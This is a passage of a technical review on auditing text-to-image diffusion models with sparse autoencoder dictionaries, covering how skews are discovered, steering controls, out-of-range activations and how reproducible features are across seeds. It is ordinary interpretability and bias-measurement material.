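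*Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) further trains the diffusion model itself on pictures from one country and records how its weights change. Those changes capture what the new pictures added, not what the generator assumed before. Places are also harder to label than gender. Classifiers can label the gender of a generated face fairly reliably, but many kitchens could be in any of a dozen countries. None of these studies has probed the denoiser on "a photo of a street" as Zaleska and colleagues did on "a photo of a person".

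## Can a dictionary find skews that nobody was looking for?

The studies of gender, race and culture began with an attribute the researchers had chosen. Bohacek and colleagues instead compared generated pictures with real ones on all 32,000 features of their dictionary and looked for the largest differences. They found differences in palm trees, wood grain and the shadows under animals, which few auditors would think to check.

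### Scoring 32,000 features

The researchers sampled 10,000 captioned images from LAION, a huge collection of web images that supplied training data for all four generators in the study: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Each generator drew one picture from every caption. DINOv2 then converted each real or generated picture into 261 vectors, and the dictionary described each vector using at most five features. For each feature k, the researchers calculated:

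δ(k) = σ(mean score in generated pictures − mean score in real pictures)

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. The researchers call a feature "exaggerated" if δ is above 0.9 (a difference above about 2.2) and "suppressed" if δ is below 0.1 (a difference below about −2.2).

The paper's definition includes a second formula that should be equivalent but, read literally, gives the opposite result. This formula treats a feature's activity as its energy, and in physics low energy means high probability, so a more active feature counts as less probable. One appendix also subtracts the averages in the opposite order. The published examples only make sense if δ is the generated average minus the real average, so a high δ means the generator over-produces the feature.

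The difference needed to reach a cut-off also depends on the "temperature" the researchers applied to the sigmoid, which normally means dividing the difference by a constant first. They used 0.8 for the main results and 0.4 when studying rare features. A difference of 1 gives a δ of 0.73 without a temperature, 0.78 at 0.8 and 0.92 at 0.4, so the same feature could count as exaggerated in one analysis but not in another. The order of the features stays the same, so δ is more useful for ranking them than for measuring how large a skew is.

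### What the generators add and leave out

The over-produced features include wooden backgrounds, palm trees and shadows under animals. Because δ compares average scores, it can rise without the feature appearing in more pictures. The animal shadows, for example, were nearly solid black in the generated pictures and subtler in the photographs.

The under-produced features include bird feeders, glossy DVD discs and blank white areas on documents. All four generators failed to reproduce the white areas, even when the caption called for them. Only Kandinsky left out pans. The researchers also looked for a feature that only one generator exaggerated, but found no clear example.

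Only the over-produced features look like implicit assumptions. To check two of the under-produced ones, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 prompts asking for each, generated five pictures per prompt and reviewed them by hand. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw a DVD disc, although each model could draw the other object. Failing to draw something on request is a different problem from adding something nobody asked for. The researchers report no such test for palm trees or any other over-produced feature.

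Features that were rare in the real photographs tended to have larger discrepancies, especially if the generators under-produced them. The researchers conclude that many of the discrepancies arise because the concepts are rare in the training data.

They also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further on human preferences between pictures. The tuned version's pictures were typically closer to the matching photographs, which the researchers take as a sign that tuning made the mix of features more faithful. But this test measured the distance between individual pictures, which a stronger default can reduce. For example, if 70% of the photographs captioned "roses" show red roses and 30% show white ones, a generator that draws the two colours in the same proportions will match the colour in the paired photograph 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A generator that always draws red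 will match it 70% of the time.

### What the comparison can miss

Like any output audit, the method can't show whether a palm tree comes from the text encoder, the denoiser or the settings used to generate the picture. One such setting, guidance, multiplies the prompt's effect on each denoising step, which makes pictures fit the prompt better but vary less. The researchers set it to 7.5 for three generators and 4 for Kandinsky, whose scores were the least lopsided towards suppression (skewness of −0.23, compared with −0.40 to −0.54 for the others). The generators differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, but some of the skews might shrink with lower guidance.

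As the researchers acknowledge, the method also misses anything that DINOv2 and the dictionary represent poorly, which probably includes countries. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 dictionaries on activations from five vision models and found that the choice of model accounted for most of the variation in their results. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of autoencoder is biased towards certain kinds of concept. Bohacek and colleagues trained their dictionary on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, so its features may not fit documents and product graphics from the web well.

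Web captions often leave out most of what a photograph shows. This explains some of the largest differences between individual pictures, as the researchers note, but it shouldn't bias δ. If half the photographs captioned "a house by the sea" contain palm trees and a generator adds them half the time, its images will often differ from the paired photographs, but the averages for the two sets will be about equal. The wording of the captions is a bigger problem. Many are product descriptions, unlike the prompts people write, so a skew found with them might not appear for an ordinary prompt such as "a beach".

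A more serious limitation is that the baseline is web images rather than real-world frequencies. If nine in ten web pictures of CEOs show men and so do nine in ten generated ones, δ will be close to 0.5. The method detects what a generator exaggerates or loses from its training data, but not the stereotypes it copies faithfully. Orgad and her co-authors traced implicit assumptions to correlations in this kind of data, so the method could miss many of the defaults that auditors care about.

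The baseline also only approximates the training data. The sample comes from a later version of LAION with more unsafe content removed, and includes only images whose links still worked. The generators' developers may have trained on differently filtered subsets. If the developers had removed dull pictures of documents, for example, the generators would show blank paper less often than this sample does, even if they reproduced their own training data perfectly.

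Finally, δ averages over all the captions, so if a generator drew too many women as nurses and too few as CEOs, the two errors could cancel out. In an appendix, the researchers compare how often pairs of features occur together. Generated and real pictures had a similar number of pairs, but a substantial portion of the pairs differed. An auditor looking for assumptions about nurses would need to know which pairs differed.

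### Could the extremes be chance?

With 32,000 features, some large differences could appear by luck. The researchers answer this with a formula that limits how far chance can move δ. If a feature's scores lie within a range of width M, and n is the number of picture pairs, the probability that the measured δ is off by more than ε is at most:

2 exp(−2nε² / L²), where L = M/4

The proof contains a small mistake. It adds up the effects of 2n pictures but loses a factor of two, so the exponent should be half as large. The largest scores are around 10, according to the paper. With that range and the corrected exponent, the 95% limit is ±0.05 for a single feature and ±0.09 for all 32,000 at once, so chance alone could not move a feature from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9.

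However, a rare feature could not reach those extremes under the same assumptions. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 photographs contain a bird feeder, each with a score of 10. The average score is 0.02, so a generator that never drew a bird feeder would have a δ of 0.495. For δ to fall below 0.1, about a fifth of the photographs would have to contain one, which is implausible. Either some pictures have scores far above 10 or the researchers rescaled the differences. They mention a normalisation step but don't define it.

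In both cases, the limit is of little use for rare features. Much higher scores would make M larger and the limit much weaker. If the researchers had averaged only over pictures that contain the feature, n would be 20 for bird feeders, and the limit would be wider than the whole 0-to-1 scale. Chance could therefore explain part of the finding that rare features have larger discrepancies. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the problem was worse for suppressed features, because noise should raise scores about as often as it lowers them.

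Agreement between generators seems to offer only limited reassurance, because the researchers compared all four with the same photographs. If the sample happened to contain unusually many bird feeders, all four would appear to under-produce them. The δ scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, while version 1.5 had correlations of 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. In the simplest case, where the photographs and the two sets of generated pictures all vary independently and by the same amount, the shared photographs alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The 0.82 is well above this, but the other two aren't. Using a different half of the photographs for each generator would remove the problem.

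Economists face the same difficulty when they search thousands of survey answers for unexpected themes. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses a sparse dictionary to record which of about 10,000 features each text contains, and tests every feature for a difference between two groups. The researcher chooses a number k, and the test thresholds keep the probability of k or more false discoveries below a chosen level. A language model then names the features that pass, and Carlson checks the names on texts that the model hasn't seen. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the expected share of false discoveries instead. It gives each feature an artificial copy with similar statistical properties but no connection to the outcome, and keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. Either method could in principle be adapted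 to compare real and generated pictures.

### Rare attributes inside the generator

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, also search without a list of attributes, but they use the generator's own activations and no photographs. They generate many pictures from one prompt, train a dictionary on the denoiser's bottleneck and rank each feature by a "minority score":

s = d × (1 − ν)

Here ν is the share of pictures in which the feature is active, and d measures how much those pictures differ from the average picture according to CLIP. Both run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Rarity alone would also pick out features that are just noise, so a high score requires the pictures to be distinctive as well.

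For doctors, the search found features for a female doctor, a doctor in a framed portrait and a doctor with a medical chart in the background. Like "female nurse", "female doctor" is a merged feature, but here the merging helps because the feature stands out in a generator that mostly draws male doctors.

According to two vision-language models, an attribute found with the occupation prompts appeared on average in about 20% of the pictures from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. In a separate test, 25 people counted the attributes in sets of ten Stable Diffusion pictures. The average count ranged from 0.7 for CEOs to 2.6 for sheriffs.

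These checks confirm that the attributes are rare, but not that they are rarer than they should be. Few real photographs of doctors are framed portraits, so the rarity of that feature is hardly evidence of a skew. An auditor still needs a reference to decide whether female doctors are under-represented. The method also can't find an attribute that never appears. The method worked on the transformer FLUX.1 too, but more of the high-scoring features there were hard to interpret.

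### Discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Their evidence comes from language models. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on a dictionary's features did no better than those trained on the original activations. This is unsurprising because a dictionary's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. In another evaluation, prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a feature.

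Dictionaries did better when researchers didn't know the answer in advance. In one study, researchers used them to find which themes in news headlines predict how many readers engage. The resulting hypotheses held up more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly.

Peng and colleagues' best argument is that an auditor can check a discovered concept without relying on the feature that led to it. Once an auditor suspects a skew involving palm trees, people can look for palm trees in the pictures and ignore the dictionary. An unreliable feature then wastes some effort, whereas in steering or classification it directly makes the result worse. But this check only catches false leads. If the dictionary has no feature for a default, it won't lead an auditor to check for that default.

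The evidence from image generators only partly fits this pattern. In DiffLens, the dictionary was most useful for changing a known attribute, gender, and did badly without labels. Peng and colleagues don't rule out such successes and mention several recent ones.

Another method, OpenBias, uses a language model to list possible biases for each prompt and a vision-language model to check the pictures for them. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that OpenBias produced only 19 different kinds of bias for 200 prompts. For "A lioness walking in tall grass", it listed the height of the grass and the colour of the animal, which were difficult for the vision-language model to judge. A dictionary of 32,000 features covers far more, though many of the features will be of no interest.

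The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of method. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) searched for differences between pairs of language models by comparing their answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. In one pair, a model had learned to assume that its user was female. Neither a dictionary nor a language model that read the answers found this assumption, because it never appeared in the text. An assumption like this is harder to miss in an image generator, since a picture of a nurse has to show a particular person. But if none of the 10,000 captions mentions a nurse, the comparison won't find what the generator assumes about nurses.

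### Checking the palm trees

To test a candidate skew, an auditor could first turn the feature behind it into a claim about pictures. For a palm tree feature, the auditor would look at the generated images in which it is most active, together with their captions, and might conclude that the generator adds palm trees to seaside scenes whose captions don't mention them.

Automatic naming can mislabel features. When Bohacek and colleagues showed ChatGPT a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap marking the wood, it named the ring. Explaining the heatmap in more detail didn't help, and ChatGPT identified the wood only when the researchers masked the rest of the picture. Backgrounds make up much of what the generators exaggerate, so an auditor should mask everything outside the marked area or name the features by hand.

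The auditor next needs new captions, because any that helped to select the feature will tend to overstate the skew. They could generate a picture for each of 600 unused seaside captions from the same web collection. Prompts from an automated search like the one by Plitsis and colleagues wouldn't be suitable for estimating how common the skew is, because that search is designed to find the most skewed results.

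People then mark which pictures contain a palm tree, without knowing which are real. Suppose that in 53 of the 600 pairs only the generated picture has one, and in 17 only the photograph does. Kempf and colleagues recommend two measures for such results: how often the two pictures in a pair differ (70 of 600 pairs, or 12%) and how often the difference goes in the predicted direction (53 of 70, or 76%). If the generator had no skew, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 50,000 tries. That is strong evidence if the auditor is testing 20 candidates. But with 32,000 independent tests, at least one such result would have a nearly even chance of occurring by luck, so the auditor should use one set of captions to find candidates and another to test them.

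If people find palm trees equally often in both sets, the feature may respond to something else, such as blurred leaves, or the generated palm trees may be larger and clearer. If people's counts confirm the skew, the auditor still needs to generate many pictures for ordinary prompts such as "a beach" and "a hotel pool" and compare them with photographs of such places. Repeating the test with lower guidance would show how much of the skew comes from that setting. A prompt for "a beach in Norway" would show whether the generator adds palm trees even where they don't belong.

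## Does changing a feature show that the generator uses it?

Counting palm trees can confirm that a generator adds them to beaches, but not how it does so. To find out which features are responsible for something in a picture, researchers use steering, as in DiffLens's experiments on gender. The argument behind such experiments has three steps:

1. The feature is active when X appears in the picture.
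2. Changing the feature changes X.
3. So the generator normally produces X by means of this feature.

Each step in this inference can fail. A feature can be active alongside X because it represents something that usually accompanies X. An edit can remove X by ruining the whole image, or change X only because almost any large edit would. Even a clean edit shows only that the feature can affect X, not that the generator normally uses it to produce X.

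### Suppressing an object

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tested what happens when researchers suppress the features for an object, such as a horse, while the generator is drawing it. They used four dictionaries. Three were for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with further training on stylised pictures:

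- **SAeUron** learns its features without labels.
- **SAEmnesia** uses labels during training to tie each object to a single feature.
- **G-SAE** also uses labels. Its developers designed it for language models, and Cassano and colleagues adapted it.

The fourth was Surkov and colleagues' dictionary for SDXL Turbo. The tests covered 20 kinds of object.

With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, the researchers find the image positions (patches) where an object's feature has an above-average score z, and replace the score with:

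z′ = γ · μ · z

Here μ is the feature's average score in pictures of the object, and γ is a negative number between −1 and −30. These dictionaries never produce a negative score in normal use, so the decoder receives an input it never received in training. With the other two dictionaries, the researchers instead shift the activation along the feature's direction. In their horse example, weak suppression left part of the horse in place and strong suppression damaged the picture, so the methods search for a suitable γ for each object.

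The researchers then used a vision-language model to detect artefacts such as grey blobs, blank areas and ghostly outlines. It found them in 2% of untouched pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo. The table shows the results after suppression, and after replacing the patches that contained the object instead.

| Dictionary | Activation values outside the normal range | Artefacts, suppression | Artefacts, replacement | Object gone, suppression | Object gone, replacement |
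|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 28% | 57% | 16% | 87% | 85% |
| SAEmnesia | 28% | 50% | 16% | 95% | 91% |
| G-SAE | 19% | 43% | 23% | 78% | 94% |
| SDXL Turbo | 84% | 61% | 8% | 14% | 14% |

For the replacement treatment, the researchers used the same features only to locate the object. They marked the patches where the object's feature was active, plus the neighbouring patches, and replaced each marked patch's activation with that of a random unmarked patch from the same picture and step.

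The difference was even larger in people's judgements than in the vision-language model's. Eighteen people judged 150 pictures and found artefacts in 91% of those with SAEmnesia's suppression, 10% of those with replacement and none of the untouched ones. The model's figures for the same pictures were 40%, 14% and 10%.

Replacement works only if the features mark roughly the right patches, so these results are good evidence that the features detect objects. But the detection is incomplete. When the researchers replaced only the marked patches and not their neighbours, the object disappeared from 49% of pictures instead of 85% with SAeUron, and from 78% instead of 91% with SAEmnesia. The generator evidently keeps some information about an object where the object's feature is inactive or only weakly active. Replacement also did not improve results for people, the subject of most audits. With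 SAeUron, 31% of the pictures from which the researchers tried to remove a person had artefacts under either treatment.

The results are much weaker evidence that the generator uses the horse feature to draw horses. An object counts as removed whenever a classifier no longer recognises it, so a grey blob in place of a horse is a success. About half the pictures were damaged, and many horses may have disappeared because of that damage rather than because the generator lost a component it needed. Replacement avoids most of the damage, but it overwrites everything in a patch, so it can't show that the feature itself mattered.

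The results also don't show that the features play no part. Multiplying any feature's score by a large negative number might spoil the picture, and Cassano and colleagues didn't compare the object features with random ones. The SDXL Turbo test is particularly weak evidence about objects, because its dictionary came from the block that mostly handles colour, light and texture. Neither treatment removed many objects there, so the 8% artefact rate was measured mostly on pictures that still contained the object. Deleting objects was also the only kind of edit in RIEBench where this generator's features did worse than neurons.

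### Activations outside the normal range

Cassano and colleagues attribute the artefacts to out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike any that the generator produces in normal use. They compared the lengths of the activation vectors as well as their individual values. After suppression, about half the lengths fell outside the distribution seen in normal use with SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and practically all did with the other two dictionaries. G-SAE had the fewest artefacts although nearly all its vectors had abnormal lengths, so neither measure alone predicts how severe the artefacts will be.

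Much milder edits can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation has two numbers and every normal activation lies within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal, but combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, or about 41% too far out. In language models, Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced activations outside the normal distribution. One of them only replaced an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder.

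An unusual activation isn't always a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the edit has no effect on that layer's output. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. In the cases they call pernicious, the unusual activation triggers computations that never take place in normal use, and these may produce the result the researcher expects. For example, if the edit makes a horse disappear from the image, the researcher may conclude that the generator normally draws horses with this feature, although the edit worked through different computations.

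In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how to detect this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but could become active when an edit pushed later layers into an unusual state. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

Measuring how far the edited activation lies from normal ones worked poorly for detecting edits that acted through a hidden pathway. On a task where the models chose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at picking out these edits, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The edits tended to be closer to normal than the others. The researchers got better results by forcing each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has in normal runs and measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This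 method scored 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

Hidden pathways may rarely matter in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons operating outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised edit on one task. Image generators could differ from all of these language models.

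The replacement treatment has a related weakness. Each activation it inserts is normal by itself, because it comes from the same picture, but the resulting combination may be unusual, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a field. Cassano and colleagues found that the distribution of the replacement activations closely matched that of all the patches, but this comparison can't detect unusual arrangements.

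### One feature at ten strengths

*D-Scope* tests whether a single feature is enough to make a requested change, such as turning a dress red. The researchers trained 150 dictionaries of 18,432 features each on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The dictionaries cover five layers, three types of sparse autoencoder and five ways of preparing the data.

As with FLUX.1, accurate reconstruction didn't mean that a dictionary had many working features. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only about 280 of its features (1.5%) had been active shortly before the researchers saved it. A dictionary for a late layer explained 94.5% and used all its features.

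To find a feature for "red dress", the researchers collected the 64 image patches that most strongly activated each feature, taking only one patch from any picture. They averaged the patches' vectors from SigLIP 2, a model that compares images with text, and chose the feature whose average was closest to the vector for "red dress". Searching with the difference between the vectors for "red dress" and "dress" gave better results because it avoided selecting features for dresses in general. They then added the chosen feature's direction to every patch of the dress at every step.

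The benchmark has 1,000 cases: 100 changes, each in ten contexts. Half the prompts leave the attribute open, and half ask for something that conflicts with the change. Success was measured with SigLIP 2, as how much closer the edited region came to the requested description. A reference method generated a second picture from a prompt that asked for the change, and used the difference between the two pictures' activations as its direction. With the best of 15 dictionaries, a single feature achieved 86% of the reference method's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro and 86% on the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives. The averages across the dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%.

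These percentages are inflated because the researchers tried ten strengths in every case and counted only the highest score. If a useless direction moved the score up or down at random, the best of ten independent tries would still average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real boost is probably smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures. The reference method also had ten tries, but adding the same amount to both scores brings their ratio closer to 100%. On SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary gained 33.4 thousandths of similarity and the reference method gained 38.8, a ratio of 86%. If picking the best try added 10 thousandths to each, the ratio without that boost would be 81%. If it added 20, the ratio would be 71%.

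One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the bonus matters. On SANA-Sprint, the reference method scored 38.8, slightly higher than the 37.9 for a single try at generating a picture from the prompt that asked for the change. On the other two models, however, the prompt scored higher.

SigLIP 2 also chose the feature, picked the strength and scored the result, so any mistake it makes about what a red dress looks like affects all three. The benchmark doesn't include random directions for comparison, so it can't show how much a random push of the same size would have raised the score. The strongest pushes added a vector 1.5 times as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, the result is √(1 + 1.5²), or about 1.8, times the typical length.

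Someone editing a picture can reasonably try ten edit strengths and keep the best result. Even without the problem of selecting the best result, the benchmark would show only that changing the feature can turn a dress red, not that the feature determines the dress's colour when nobody intervenes.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does include a control. The researchers suppressed the features for ten artistic styles, such as mosaic and watercolour, then repeated each test with a different style's feature. They report results for the dictionary that suppressed styles best while leaving at least 90% of other styles and objects recognisable. On SANA-Sprint, suppressing a style's own feature made the style unrecognisable in 54% of pictures, compared with 3.5% when they suppressed a different style's feature. On Nitro, the figures were 44% and 1.2%.

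The control is useful because it can reveal when an edit works mainly through general disruption. With a dictionary that failed the 90% requirement, suppressing the right feature removed the style from 89% of SANA-Sprint's pictures, much more than 54%. But suppressing the wrong feature removed it from 49.5%, so most of the apparent success may have come from general disruption. The control is weak, however, because the edit applies only where the feature is active. A mosaic feature is probably inactive in most of a watercolour, so suppressing it may change very little.

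### Features that respond and features that produce

A feature that reliably responds to a concept may be a poor choice for producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed this for the language model Gemma 2. They first listed the 20 words that each feature's direction most favours as the next word. They then gave the feature two scores:

- **The input score** is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly that are also on its list.
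- **The output score** measures how much more likely a word on the list becomes when the researchers strongly boost the feature after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones. One early feature responded to the word "primary", but boosting it either did nothing or made the model write "school" over and over. A late feature had an input score of zero, yet boosting it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

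Choosing features by output score also improved steering. On a standard benchmark, the best scores for two layers were 0.546 and 0.470. When Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark's original tests of sparse autoencoders without selecting features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so selection multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The original tests had produced scores of 0.191 and 0.140, and the rest of the improvement over them came from other differences between the experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features only by their activity statistics made steering in language models less effective than it could be.

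Another reason to expect this difference in a diffusion model is that the denoiser processes the picture again at every step, so a horse that took shape early is part of its input later. A feature active at step 30 may just be responding to a horse already there. To find features that produce horses, an auditor would have to boost each candidate before any horse has appeared, using a neutral prompt, and ask people who don't know the feature's name what changed. Olson and colleagues labelled features by the effects of steering, which is closer to this test than labelling them by the pictures that activate them most.

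In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied what editing a feature adds to an explanation of it. They worked with vision encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, and used a separate decoder to turn edited vectors back into pictures. One feature was active on birds with pale tails, but it could have stood for the tail's colour, its pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it stood for colour.

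In a test of how much edited pictures help, a language model predicted which of two similar pictures would activate a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On bird photographs encoded by DINOv3, the language model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the pictures that activated the feature most. Adding only edited pictures raised this to 68.2%, adding only pictures with low activity raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. The edits helped a little, but ordinary pictures with low activity helped more and don't require any intervention.

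Gu and colleagues also ran the edited pictures through the encoder again. When they had strengthened or weakened a single patch feature, its activity in the new picture moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For features of the whole image, which they edited by combining many patch features, it did so 87% of the time. The separate decoder may account for some of the failures, so these figures don't carry over directly to image generators, but the same check would work on them. An auditor could strengthen a "horse" feature, add a little noise to the finished picture, run it through the denoiser without any edit and see whether the feature is more active.

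### Controls for a causal claim

Four controls would make it much easier to tell whether a generator uses a feature, but none of the main experiments in this section includes all four.

| Experiment | Comparison edit | Strengths | Normal range | Unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing objects (Cassano and colleagues) | None | Six to nine tried, one kept per object | Measured, often exceeded | Checked |
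| Adding a feature (*D-Scope*) | None with random directions | Ten tried, best one kept per case | Not measured | Checked |
| Suppressing styles (*D-Scope*) | Another style's feature | One | Not measured | Checked |
| Editing whole-image features (Gu and colleagues) | Random active features | Many compared | Not measured | Checked |

**Random directions of equal size** show how much any edit of that size would change the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models, used 50 random directions per layer, scaled to match the peak activity of real features. A single random direction isn't enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Comparisons also need to account for the size of the edit. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the selected features changed the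 target about 33 times as much as random active features did, but the edits were also about four times as large. Relative to edit size, the advantage was roughly tenfold. Random directions may also point where real activations seldom vary, so an auditor should include some active but unrelated features.

Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether its effect grows steadily or appears only when the edit is extreme. In one *D-Scope* example, doubling the strength brought no further gain in the target region but nearly doubled the changes outside it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested random directions at six strengths, some positive and some negative, and added an unrelated feature and new prompts as controls. An auditor who needs a single strength should choose it using one set of images and report results from another.

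An edit is less likely to work by an abnormal route if it keeps activations within the normal range. An auditor can give the feature a score that it has in an ordinary run, rather than multiplying its score by −30. The auditor should then check the lengths and values of activations in both the edited layer and later layers, because Liu and Chen found that checking only the edited layer can mislead.

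Checking unrelated content shows whether the edit changes only X. When Cassano and colleagues suppressed objects with SAeUron, a classifier recognised the style in 74% of pictures, compared with 87% after replacement. Changes to unrelated content can also show that a feature represents something broader than its name suggests.

To test the "female nurse" feature, an auditor could take 100 runs of "a photo of a nurse" that produced women and repeat them with the same noise, lowering the feature to its typical score when the generator draws a man. Suppose 60 of the new pictures showed men, compared with three after random edits of the same size, and the uniforms and backgrounds stayed the same. That would be strong evidence that the generator relies on the feature in ordinary runs. If men appeared only when the auditor lowered the score by several times that amount, the feature could influence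 gender without normally deciding it. If edits of any size changed nothing, the feature might only be responding to women already in the picture, or other features might carry the same information.

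## Would another dictionary have found the same features?

An auditor might show that a generator relies on a "female nurse" feature, then train a second dictionary on the same activations and find no such feature. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary even when the data and settings are identical.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the size of this effect in language models. They trained dictionaries that differed only in the seed, then matched their features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7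 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in both the encoder and the decoder.

Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched features were interpretable, although shared features had more accurate descriptions on average. One dictionary had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who saw only the first feature could not have known that it depended on the seed.

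The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, and it was lower for TopK dictionaries than for the older type with a penalty on the scores. DiffLens and *Where Culture Fades* both use TopK dictionaries, which should reduce the overlap, but theirs have only about 4,000 to 5,000 features, which should increase it. The 30% figure is therefore not an estimate for image generators.

### Missing, or described along other axes?

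A feature with no match could be absent from the second dictionary, or the second dictionary could describe the same information with different directions. To investigate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a similar direction. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Around 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% had one in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, though the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

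As a group, the unstable features occupied a lower-dimensional region of the activation space than the stable ones did, and that region was much the same across seeds. Suppose a generator stores lighting as a point on a plane, with brightness along one axis and warmth along the other. One dictionary might describe the plane with features for "bright" and "warm", and another with "candlelight" and "overcast", even though both cover the same information.

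The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but as the researchers say, it doesn't show that the mechanism explains every unstable feature in a real model.

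If a "female nurse" feature is missing from the second dictionary, the auditor should check whether a few of that dictionary's features add up to nearly the same direction. If they do, changing them together should have a similar effect on the pictures to changing the original feature.

Removing unstable features made little difference to how well GPT-2 predicted text, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, and auditors often care about rare features. If an image generator has a strong default of drawing nurses as women, a "male nurse" feature is rarely active, so it may be among the features that depend most on the seed.

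### A neat gallery from an untrained network

People usually find a feature convincing, whether or not it is stable, because the twenty pictures in its gallery plainly have something in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be less impressed by this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature.

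In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. When the researchers replaced the word vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell close to chance. Much of the structure that makes features easy to describe therefore seems to come from the text.

A short calculation shows how that structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions, so that x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero scores. A layer with random weights W turns this into:

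Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse scores z the same, so a dictionary can still recover the scores. Real layers also contain steps that aren't multiplications, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve the sparse structure or add to it.

A denoiser receives a noisy picture and the text encoder's vectors. Even if its weights were random, its inputs would still include blue skies, stripes and the word "nurse", so a dictionary trained on it might well yield galleries of consistent examples for all three. A gallery therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the input, but not that the generator learned anything about nurses, let alone that it assumes they are women. The problem is worst late in a run, when the input is an almost finished picture. It affects steering experiments less, because a denoiser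 with random weights can't draw a person. If steering a feature turns men into women in finished pictures, the feature must be acting through something the generator learned.

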